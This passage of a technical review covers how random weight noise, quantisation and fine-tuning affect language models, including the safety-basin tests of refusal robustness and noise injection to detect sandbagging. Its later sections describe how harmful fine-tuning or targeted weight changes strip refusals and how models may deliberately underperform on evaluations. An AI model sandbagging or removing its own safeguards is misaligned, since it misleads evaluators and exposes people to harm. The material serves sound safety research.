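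| 128 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 51.0 |

Extending training from 64 to 128 billion tokens lowers the noise-free perplexity by 1.0 but increases the damage from weak noise by 1.8, so the noisy model gets worse. With strong noise, the model starts getting worse after 16 billion tokens. The best training length depends on how much noise will be added, and without noise the longest run is still the best.

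Springer and colleagues label their values perplexity, but some are probably the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. They plot only fine-tuned models whose perplexity stays below 6, which would be implausibly low for models this small. The turning point is the same on both scales, because perplexity rises whenever the loss does.

The Sandia team's image classifiers were also most accurate under strong noise at a point in training before their clean accuracy peaked, although those measurements came from single training runs.

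### What each new feature costs

To explain the U, Springer and colleagues analysed a network with two layers and no nonlinearities that learns to reproduce a fixed linear map. The map consists of d independent features with strengths s₁ > s₂ > … > s_d (its singular values). Earlier theorists had shown that such a network, starting from very small weights, learns the features one after another, beginning with the strongest. Once it has learned n of them, its average loss with absolute noise on every weight is

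Σ_{i>n} s_i² + 2dσ² · Σ_{i≤n} s_i + d³σ⁴

The first sum is the loss from features the network has not learned yet. The second is the damage noise does to the features it has learned. The last term is the same at every stage.

A feature of strength s passes through two weights of size √s in a row, as in the chain of two neurons, and each weight multiplies the noise in the other layer. Before the network learns the feature, both weights are close to zero, so little of that noise reaches the output. Once the network has learned it, the noise on d weights in each layer reaches the output, which gives the factor 2d.

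Learning feature n removes s_n² from the noisy network's loss and adds 2dσ²s_n, so the loss falls only if s_n is greater than 2dσ². Each feature is weaker than the one before it, so once one fails this test, all the later ones fail too. The next table applies the formula to four features with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5.

| Features learned | Clean loss | Noisy loss, σ² = 0.1 | Noisy loss, σ² = 0.2 |
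|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 9.09 | 14.21 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 6.69 | 13.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 6.49 | 14.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.64 | 14.56 |

With σ² = 0.1, a feature is worth learning only if its strength is above 0.8, so learning the fourth does more harm than good. With σ² = 0.2, the limit rises to 1.6, and the third feature also falls below it. If σ² is below 0.0625, all four features are worth learning and there is no U-shaped curve.

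The model shows that damage can grow simply because a network has learned more. It is trained in infinitely small steps, which leaves out the learning rate, so it cannot show whether the learning rate matters in a real language model.

### From noise to fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models on ten data sets, including school mathematics, program code and the classification of film reviews. The distance that fine-tuning moved the weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining, so they could use a fixed learning rate much as they had used a fixed σ. As with Gaussian noise, fine-tuning at a given rate worsened the prediction of C4 text more after longer pretraining, and at high rates perplexity on C4 first fell and then rose as pretraining lengthened.

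An engineer would normally choose the learning rate that works best for the new task. When Springer and colleagues did this for each model, for four of the six tasks in their main results, perplexity on C4 still eventually got worse with longer pretraining. Perplexity on the new task got worse for two of the six. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

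For a test at a more realistic size, they fine-tuned published checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did about 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion. In AlpacaEval, another language model judges the answers, here by comparing them with those of a reference version of the model being tested. The later checkpoint also did 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, although it had been the best of these checkpoints before fine-tuning. The scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

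After training to answer questions about images, later checkpoints of OLMo-1B scored higher on the image tasks but lower on one test of everyday physical reasoning. So the harm depends on the task as well as on the checkpoint. *The Butterfly Effect* found higher loss barriers after long pretraining, which also suggests that more pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable.

Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the 1-billion-weight model began to get worse at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-weight model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

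### Whether random noise can stand in for fine-tuning

Noise has no purpose, while fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that improve the new task. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula that makes the difference clear. For a small change Δ in the weights of a well-trained model, the pretraining loss rises by about

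½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. For Gaussian noise, κ is on average the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights. For fine-tuning it is the curvature in one particular direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 0. Random changes of length 1 add 2.5 to the loss on average, but a fine-tuning run of the same length could add 5 or nothing, depending on which weight it changes.

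Watts and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, measured κ along the actual path of fine-tuning in models with 60 million weights. κ rose with the amount of pretraining, as the damage from random noise had in the earlier experiment. This is good evidence that noise can put differently trained versions of a model in the right order.

Predicting the size of the loss is harder. Springer and colleagues found that large changes to the weights, whether from noise or from fine-tuning on news articles, raised the loss much more than the curvature formula predicted. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned on program code and found that the formula usually overestimated the damage. Both results may be right, since the data and models differed, but an engineer could not rely on curvature alone to predict how much a model will forget.

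The loss of general ability during fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at several learning rates. Among versions with the same training loss on the new task, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. A noise test with a fixed σ doesn't account for the learning rate. It can show that a late checkpoint is more sensitive, but a developer may be able to limit the loss by fine-tuning that checkpoint at a lower rate.

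### Longer training or a falling learning rate

Rofin and colleagues also questioned whether the number of tokens is the cause. They added Gaussian noise to checkpoints of five language models and measured how much the predictions changed, using the KL divergence between the noisy and clean models. Two of these models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Apertus with 8 billion, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run and then at a decaying one. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat over trillions of tokens at the constant rate, then rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the harm from fine-tuning jumped at the same time.

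Their explanation starts from a limit on how narrow a valley training can settle in. If d is a small distance from the minimum, the formula (1 − γH) · d from the comparison of two copies gives the distance after one step. When the learning rate γ times the curvature H is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends up further away than it began. Training can therefore only stay in valleys with a curvature below 20 when γ is 0.1, or below 200 when γ is 0.01. Lowering the learning rate lets the weights move into narrower valleys, where the same noise does more harm.

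This limit holds for plain gradient descent, but language models use optimisers that adjust the step for each weight. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their correlational evidence from published models does not prove that the falling learning rate causes the sensitivity. Even if the curve is flat before the decay, a model that has trained for longer might become more sensitive when its learning rate falls. Testing this requires lowering the rate at different points in the same run.

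### Rounding the weights

Experiments of that kind have been done with quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few values. Rounding errors are not Gaussian, and they usually scale with the weights in each group, so quantisation is closer to adding relative noise. It is therefore a useful check on the results with noise of a fixed size.

Two papers from 2024 linked the damage from quantisation to the amount of training. *Scaling Laws for Precision* reports that the damage grows with the number of training tokens per weight, for three rounding methods. In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, the added loss in checkpoints of the Pythia models grew roughly as the number of training tokens to the power 0.53, so doubling the tokens increases the added loss by about 45%.

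Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that these results mostly reflect the learning rate. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six families of models, with up to 32 billion weights and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the quantisation error rose at the start of training, stayed almost level for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, the error rose slowly while the learning rate fell gradually, then rose sharply when the rate dropped steeply at the end.

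They then trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and decayed the rate separately from several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. After the decay, the 4-bit error was about the same in every run, although the longest had seen several times as much text as the shortest. The trace of the Hessian stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose during each decay, so the damage from weak Gaussian noise would have followed the same pattern.

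This result seems to conflict with the controlled experiment of 2025, where the learning rate fell to zero in every run and the damage still grew with training length. The cosine schedule may be part of the reason, because a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low learning rates. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiments with a cosine schedule, the error grew noticeably with length. With a constant learning rate and a late decay, the error grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million.

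Training length also seems to matter under other learning-rate schedules. *Scaling Laws for Precision* reports that the damage still grew with longer training in a 30-million-weight model whose learning rate declined linearly. Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-weight model at a constant rate with a late decay, and it was most sensitive to quantisation after the longest runs. Those runs reached 3,200 tokens per weight, compared with about 625 for the 160-million-weight model whose error did not grow. The decay took up 10% of each run, so longer runs also had longer decays.

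The falling learning rate probably explains most of the increase within a single run. Very long training may add to it in small models. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to train models on up to thousands of tokens per weight and keep the decay phase the same length in every run.

More training can also make a model less fragile. After SmolLM3's main pretraining, a stage of training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding. The next stage, on reasoning, increased the damage again, and fine-tuning then reduced it.

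Averaging checkpoints is one way to avoid decaying the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights of checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of their 160-million-parameter model. Without quantisation, the averaged model was worse than versions trained with learning-rate decay, but with 3-bit weights it was as good or better. They also found that a higher learning rate could reduce the quantisation error without raising the loss of the unquantised model.

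### Pretraining for flatter solutions

If narrow valleys are the problem, training that favours flat ones should help. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM, which favours flat valleys, or AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. Before any noise or rounding, the loss with SAM was similar or slightly worse. Gaussian noise did less damage to the SAM models, and the difference was greatest after the longest training. In the 60-million-weight model, 4-bit rounding after 24 billion tokens added 0.08 to the loss with SAM and 0.14 with AdamW. In the longest runs, the added loss with SAM was between a third and a half of that with AdamW.

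SAM made an even larger difference after fine-tuning. When the 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on program code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with SAM (about 11% in perplexity) and by 0.5 with AdamW (about 65%), although both versions learned the new task equally well. The SAM models also forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same clean loss, to check whether SAM had only trained more slowly and so resembled an earlier checkpoint.

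Models trained with SAM still became more sensitive as the number of tokens grew, but the curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose more slowly than with AdamW. On several tasks where the AdamW models had begun to get worse, the SAM models' performance after fine-tuning kept improving up to the longest runs. The SAM models may still begin to get worse in longer runs.

Changing the learning rate had similar effects without extra computation. The clean loss was lowest when the learning-rate decay took 20% of training, but models forgot least during fine-tuning when it took 5%, the shortest decay tried. A peak learning rate ten times the best one for clean loss also reduced the damage from quantisation. Choosing these settings by clean loss alone may therefore produce a more fragile model.

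To limit SAM's extra computation, Watts and colleagues also tried using it only during the decay phase. This added about 10% to the training computation and kept much of the benefit. They then took an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The average benchmark score was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. After 4-bit quantisation, the SAM version lost 40% less of its score than the AdamW version. After fine-tuning, it lost 31% less on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. SAM did not reduce forgetting on a collection of texts about music, and Watts and colleagues do not know why.

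## Whether a chat model still refuses after random weight noise

Developers train chat models to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A model can stop refusing while it still writes fluently and answers ordinary questions well, so its accuracy and perplexity may not show the change. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this: add random noise to a chat model's weights and count how many harmful requests it then answers.

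### Moving the weights along a line

The program draws a Gaussian random number for every weight. Together these numbers form a direction, d, in which the weights can move. The program then rescales the part of d that belongs to each layer i until it is as long as the layer's own list of weights, θ_i:

d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖

The noisy model has the weights θ + α·d̂, where α sets the amount of noise. Suppose a layer has two weights, 3 and 4, so its length is 5. A draw of (1.2, −0.5), rescaled to length 5, becomes (4.62, −1.92). At α = 0.1 the weights are 3.46 and 3.81, and at α = −0.1 they are 2.54 and 4.19. In a large layer, α = 0.1 amounts to noise with a σ of 10% of the layer's root-mean-square weight.

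The test uses the same random draw for every α between −0.5 and 0.5, so all the noisy weights lie on one straight line through the original weights. At each of about 20 points on the line, the noisy model replies to 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. A program searches the replies for standard refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as an answer. The attack success rate, S(α), is the percentage of requests counted as answered.

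Peng and colleagues reduce the curve to a single number, the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, where S(α) < 100

They average the score over three random directions, because using up to eight hardly changed the result. Suppose S is 100, 10, 0, 20 and 100 at five points. The condition on S removes the first and last points, and the score is the average of 100 − S over the other three, which is (90 + 100 + 80)/3 = 90. Without the condition, the average over all five points would be 54.

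Read literally, the condition means that the score does not reflect how much noise a model tolerates. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and then answers everything would score 100, and so would one that makes the same switch at α = 0.3. Peng and colleagues call the score an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in later work. The score also depends on how often the model refuses without noise, so a low score does not necessarily mean that noise did much damage.

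### Refusals hold, then collapse

Peng and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.5. Without noise, the models answered between 0.2% and 2.5% of 520 harmful requests. With a little noise, they refused about as reliably, but beyond a certain amount the refusals disappeared almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the region around the original weights where the model still refuses a "safety basin".

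The phrase search cannot distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish, and at α = ±0.5 Llama-2 produced only fragments of text. But Llama-2 wrote fluently up to about α = ±0.4, and its refusals failed before that. At α = −0.25, it solved a short arithmetic problem and answered a harmful request that the original model had refused. At α = +0.25 on the same line, it refused the request but failed to solve the problem. The curve also kept its shape when Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, replaced the phrase search.

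The result depends on the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation. The table gives VISAGE scores for the four models and two older versions.

| Model | Default prompt | No system prompt | Llama-2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none supplied | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |
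| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |

Peng and colleagues write that Llama-2's prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, improves safety in every model. It does so compared with no prompt at all, but Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 did better with their own prompts. (Another table in the paper gives Vicuna v1.5 a score of 73.3 instead of 77.4, which still puts it last of the four main models.)

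Larger models seem to tolerate more noise. Llama-2 with 13 billion weights kept refusing over a wider range of noise levels than the version with 7 billion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found the same trend across six sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear flat region. The paper used absolute noise, so differences in weight size between the models may have affected the comparison.

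Noise at σ = 0.001 did not affect refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, and at σ = 0.003 the model still gave safe replies to at least 90% of harmful requests. Its score for writing code fell from 88% without noise to 80% at σ = 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

The two teams disagree about whether the flat region is unique to refusal. Peng and colleagues found no flat region when they tested Llama-2 on three school and university subjects, so they concluded that it was unique to safety. Chen, Wei and colleagues found it for mathematics and general knowledge too. They attribute the disagreement to scoring. They marked the model's written answers as right or wrong, whereas Peng and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers, which change smoothly with noise.

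The number of refusals, like accuracy, can stay the same while noise damages the model, so the flat region doesn't show that the noise has left the refusals unchanged. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that the scoring alone doesn't explain the flat region, because the noisy model often worded its answers differently and still got them right.

### Directions that do far more harm

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals with small changes to the weights, sometimes even when the new training data are harmless. Peng and colleagues suggested that VISAGE could measure this risk in advance. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Vicuna v1.5 on different amounts of harmful data. Llama-2, which had the higher score, remained safer, answering 85–95% of the 520 requests compared with 89–97% for Vicuna. Both had lost nearly all their refusals, and a difference of a few points between two models is little support for a predictor.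 When the training data also included safe replies, both models still refused almost everything.

The later paper *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's weights can move in two directions while the model stays safe. One direction is associated with the model's safety training and the other with harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2 stayed safe 13 times as far along the first direction as along the second. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

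Yang and colleagues conclude that changes at right angles to the safety-training direction quickly destroy refusals, but this must be true of only a small subset of such changes. A random direction is also almost exactly at right angles to the safety-training direction, and models tolerate a fair amount of random noise.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction in which to change the weights, and compared it with random noise of the same length. In all three models, even the smallest step they tried in that direction removed every ability they measured. Fine-tuning fell between the two. When the new data resembled the original training data, the model behaved much as it did under random noise, but with less similar data it tolerated only smaller weight changes. Fine-tuning on harmful data made refusals collapse quickly while other abilities survived.

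### Why random noise misses them

As in *The Butterfly Effect*, random noise spreads over all directions, so it can move the weights a long way in total but only slightly along any one direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ on each of n weights, its total length is about σ√n, but it typically moves the weights by only about σ along any fixed direction. With 10 billion weights and σ = 0.004, the total length is about 400, while the movement along a given direction is typically about 0.004.

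If a model's refusals depend on a single direction and fail once the weights move by 1 along it, a deliberate change of length 1 is enough to cause the failure. Random noise of length 400 has practically no chance of causing it, because a move of 1 is 250 standard deviations of the noise along that direction. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions, the noise would still move the weights by only about 0.13 across all of them combined.

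Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (*Distance Is Not Enough*, August 2026) studied unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest. They edited weights in Qwen2.5-14B that mattered more for certain cybersecurity knowledge than for other material. As a control, they added Gaussian noise to all the weights in the model's MLP layers, about 10 billion in total.

| Change | Distance moved | MMLU | Target knowledge |
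|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.788 | 0.583 |
| Noise, σ = 0.002 | 202 | 0.778 | 0.582 |
| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 404 | 0.740 | 0.562 |
| Targeted edit | 443 | 0.668 | 0.429 |

The stronger noise moved the weights nearly as far as the edit did, but it lowered accuracy by only 2 points on the target knowledge and by 5 points on MMLU, so it did not remove the target knowledge selectively. The edit lowered accuracy by 15 points on the target knowledge and 12 points on MMLU, so it was far from perfectly selective. The experiment used one noise draw and measured knowledge instead of refusal, but it does show that the distance the weights move poorly predicts what a model has lost.

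There is a mathematical guarantee that links noise tolerance to deliberate changes, but it covers only tiny ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues adapted it from work on noisy inputs. If a model gives safe replies to a share p of requests on average under noise σ, then after any change of length D to its weights, the share under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Here Φ is again the share of the bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For Qwen2.5-7B, with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed share falls to one half when D is 0.0038. The noise has a length of about 250. The smallest change in *Distance Is Not Enough*, in a model with about a billion weights, has a length of 0.28, more than 70 times what this guarantee can usefully cover. Chen, Wei and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and it applies only if the fine-tuned model also runs with noise in its weights.

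They also propose a rule of thumb that fine-tuning meant to improve a model should do less harm than random noise. This is plausible when the fine-tuning data is similar to the original training data, but their own results show that with less similar data, refusals can fail sooner than under random noise. Passing a random-noise test is therefore weak evidence that refusals will survive fine-tuning, and even weaker evidence that they will survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. The test is more informative about accidental errors, such as those of an analog chip, if they resemble the noise used.

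Random noise can also hinder an attacker. Some prompts that get past a model's refusals are tuned to its exact weights, and Peng and colleagues found that slightly disturbing the weights made such prompts much less successful. Their Llama-2 sample had only four successful prompts, and Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker could account for the disturbance.

### How researchers use these tests now

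In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) used VISAGE to compare ways of protecting refusals during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions and compared their method with two earlier ones, Vaccine and SaLoRA, and with no protection.

| Protection | Harmful requests answered, no noise | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 21.1 |
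| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Bach and colleagues' method | 1.5% | 56.1 |

Counting refusals without noise would have made SaLoRA and the new method look almost equally good, because they differ by only 2 points on that measure. On VISAGE they differ by 24.

In the same paper, a deliberate attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 47% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 78% after unprotected fine-tuning, and 63% after fine-tuning with the new method. The new method had the best VISAGE score on Qwen, yet it left Llama open to most attacks. Bach and colleagues report VISAGE only for Qwen, so these results don't show how well the score predicts resistance to attack.

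*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding the weights on which refusals depend. To test the method, the researchers add Gaussian noise to the small share of weights it selects. In a separate control run, they add noise to an equal share chosen at random. If refusals fall more in the first run, the choice of weights must be responsible, because both runs disturb the same number of weights.

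## When noise raises the score

The tests described so far measure how much weight noise lowers accuracy or raises the loss. But a noisy copy of a language model can score higher than the original. Some researchers take this as a sign that the model had been performing below its ability, and others use random noise to search for better models.

### Noise as a test for withheld ability

Companies and governments test language models partly to find out what harm the models could do. The results would be misleading if a model deliberately did worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed adding noise to a model's weights to detect sandbagging.

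Tice and colleagues assume that deliberate underperformance depends on some mechanism in the network besides the ability itself. Some draws of noise may disrupt this mechanism and leave most of the ability intact. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions but holds back and scores 30%. If a draw of noise stops it from holding back but reduces its ability by 10 points, the score rises to 70%. Stronger noise destroys the ability too, and the score falls. An ordinary model is already performing as well as it can, so they start from the premise that noise should substantially improve it only in very rare cases.

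To test a model, they raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this for five noise draws. The noise was absolute, and beyond 0.01 the models' answers became incoherent. A full test gives about 500 noisy scores, and the result is the improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best noisy score / clean score

Tice and colleagues compared ordinary and underperforming versions of the same models in 24 combinations of model and test. The ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for the ordinary versions and from 1.18 to 10.3 for the underperforming ones. Eighteen of the 24 underperforming cases had a ratio above 1.5. The table gives some examples.

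| Model | Test | Ordinary | Underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral Large | 30 GSM8K problems | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A simple classifier given only the ratios distinguished ordinary from underperforming versions with 96% accuracy on models left out of its training. Tice and colleagues conclude that the gains are distinctive enough to be a signal without an ordinary version for comparison. That is too optimistic for small gains, because the highest ordinary ratio and the lowest underperforming one, both from Llama-3-8B, differ by only 0.035.

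The ratio also depends heavily on the clean score. A model that already scores 93% can't have a ratio above 1.08. A ratio of 10.29 is possible only if the clean score is below 10%, for example if accuracy rises from 7% to 72%. If noise only made the model that scored 7% guess at random among four answers, its score would rise to 25%, a ratio of 3.6. On a multiple-choice test, the noisy score therefore has to be well above the level of guessing to show withheld ability.

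### The best of 500 scores

Dividing the best noisy score by the clean score creates another problem, because the best of many scores is partly a matter of luck. At an accuracy of 60% on 500 questions, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

On average, the highest of 500 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. If 500 noisy copies were all exactly as good as the original and their scores were independent, the best would still score about 6.7 points too high, giving a ratio of 66.7/60, or 1.11.

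The same calculation for other clean scores and test sizes gives these ratios:

| Clean score | Ratio by chance, 100 questions | Ratio by chance, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.27 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.05 |

Chance inflates the ratio most when the clean score is low, as it is in an underperforming model. Comparing the two versions of a model therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of chance, even if both go through the same procedure. But chance could hardly explain ratios of 2 or more unless the test was very short or the clean score very low.

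Real noisy copies are not independent, because they all answer the same questions. Suppose that, of 500 questions, nearly every copy gets the same 280 right and the same 180 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. The average score is still 60%, but only the answers to those 40 questions vary between copies, so the standard deviation is √(40 × ¼), or 3.2 questions, which is 0.6 points instead of 2.2. The best of 500 copies scores about 2 points too high, and the ratio is 1.03. If neighbouring values of σ use the same draw at slightly different strengths, their scores are even more alike. But some draws may change many answers together, for instance by making the model favour the first option, which would widen the spread. The size of the selection effect therefore has to be measured.

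The experimenter can get that measurement by picking the best draw and σ on one set of questions, then testing that single copy on a held-out set. In the example, the best copy was lucky on the 40 close calls, so its expected score on new questions is 60% again. A copy that has really improved still scores higher on the held-out set. Tice and colleagues chose the best score and calculated the ratio on the same questions.

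Their case with Mistral Large shows how much this can matter on a short test. The model got two thirds of 30 mathematics problems right without noise, and two noisy copies got all 30 right. If 500 independent copies each had a two-thirds chance on every problem, the best copy would get about 27 right on average. Luck could therefore account for most of such a rise, but only about one in 400 such sets would include a perfect score, and here there were two. The two copies' written reasoning also no longer contained any discussion of holding back, which supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the score does.

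Tice and colleagues also tried up to 100 draws at a fixed σ and found that the best score of the underperforming models kept rising. Some rise is inevitable, since adding draws cannot lower the best score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best is expected to exceed the mean by 1.2 standard deviations with five draws and by 2.5 with 100.

### Searching for better models with random noise

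In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) search for the best noise draws. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 noisy copies of a pretrained model, with a σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. It scores each copy on 200 training examples of one task and keeps the best 50. These 50 copies each answer a new question, and the method returns the most common answer. They measure accuracy on separate test questions, so luck in choosing the copies does not inflate it.

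Gan and Isola tested six models, with between half a billion and 8 billion weights, on seven tasks. They compared RandOpt with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, and with other standard methods, using the same amount of training computation for each. The table gives results for Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and for MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

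| Model | Countdown: clean | RandOpt | GRPO | MATH-500: clean | RandOpt | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 19.8% | 35.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0% | 58.4% | 32.6% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 64.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 9.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 59.3% | 52.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 64.8% | 85.0% | 68.5% | 60.6% | 73.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8% | 63.6% | 10.0% | 47.0% | 59.5% | 45.1% |

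RandOpt did worse on some other tasks. On short programming problems, for example, OLMo-3-7B reached 40.5% with RandOpt and 58.5% with GRPO. The comparison also favours RandOpt, because it uses 50 answers to each test question while GRPO uses one. Gan and Isola also tested evolution strategies, which use the scores of noisy copies to improve the weights step by step. With 50 votes, evolution strategies beat RandOpt on MATH-500 in four of the six models. GRPO didn't improve Llama at all on either task in the table, so some of RandOpt's advantage with Llama may be due to a weak baseline.

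Without voting, the gains are smaller. The clean Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct model scored 58.8% on GSM8K. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, quote the original results as 67.9% for the single best copy and 76.4% for the vote.

### Why a random change can help

Gan and Isola's explanation, which gives *Neural Thickets* its title, is that many models specialised in particular tasks lie close to the weights of a large pretrained model. They made 500 noisy copies of Qwen2.5 models at σ = 0.005 and counted how many matched or beat the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the model with half a billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%.

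This is consistent with the rule that noise raises the average loss, because the rule concerns the average over all draws near a minimum, and pretraining minimises the loss over a mixture of tasks, not the loss on each one. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two tasks with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are 0.5. If noise moves the weight to 0.1, the first loss falls to 0.405, the second rises to 0.605, and the average rises to 0.505. About half of all weak noise draws help the first task, and the rest help the second. Each task's slope term averages to zero over many draws, but not over only the draws that are best for that task.

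Gan and Isola's measurements are consistent with this. They compared 500 noisy copies of each model on all seven tasks and found that copies that did well on one task often did badly on another, especially in larger models. A small experiment with curves instead of language gave similar results. When a network had been trained on several types of curve, some noisy copies continued a straight line better than the original did. Noise brought no improvement when the network had been trained only on straight lines, and without pretraining none of the noisy copies worked.

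Some of the improvement came from better answer formatting rather than specialised skill. On GSM8K, the vote of Qwen2.5-3B copies was right on 86.7% of problems. These included 19.0% of all problems on which the clean model had also found the right answer but had written it in a format that the checker rejected, and another 12.3% on which the clean model's answer was wrong. The clean model scored only about 56% under this strict check, compared with 79.8% in the main results, so the split between format and reasoning may be different in the main results.

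### Random biases on a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced large gains but questioned the explanation. They first added noise to only one block of layers in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which was enough to recover much of the gain on Countdown. They then left every weight unchanged and added the noise to the model's outputs.

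At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and in this experiment it writes the token with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues added a separate bias, drawn from a Gaussian, to the score of each token in the vocabulary. If two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and biases of −0.1 and +0.1, their scores become 1.9 and 2.0, so the model writes the second token instead of the first. If the first token had led by 3, these biases would not have changed the choice. Each set of biases makes the model slightly favor certain words. This matters only when the top scores are close, but one changed token can change the rest of a long solution.

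As in RandOpt, the program scored many such copies on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and took a vote among their answers. The table gives results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The best 50 were selected from 5,000 draws for weight noise and 1,000 for output biases. "Voting only" means a vote among 50 answers from the unchanged model, generated with ordinary random sampling of tokens.

| Task | Clean | Weight noise | Voting only | Output biases |
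|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
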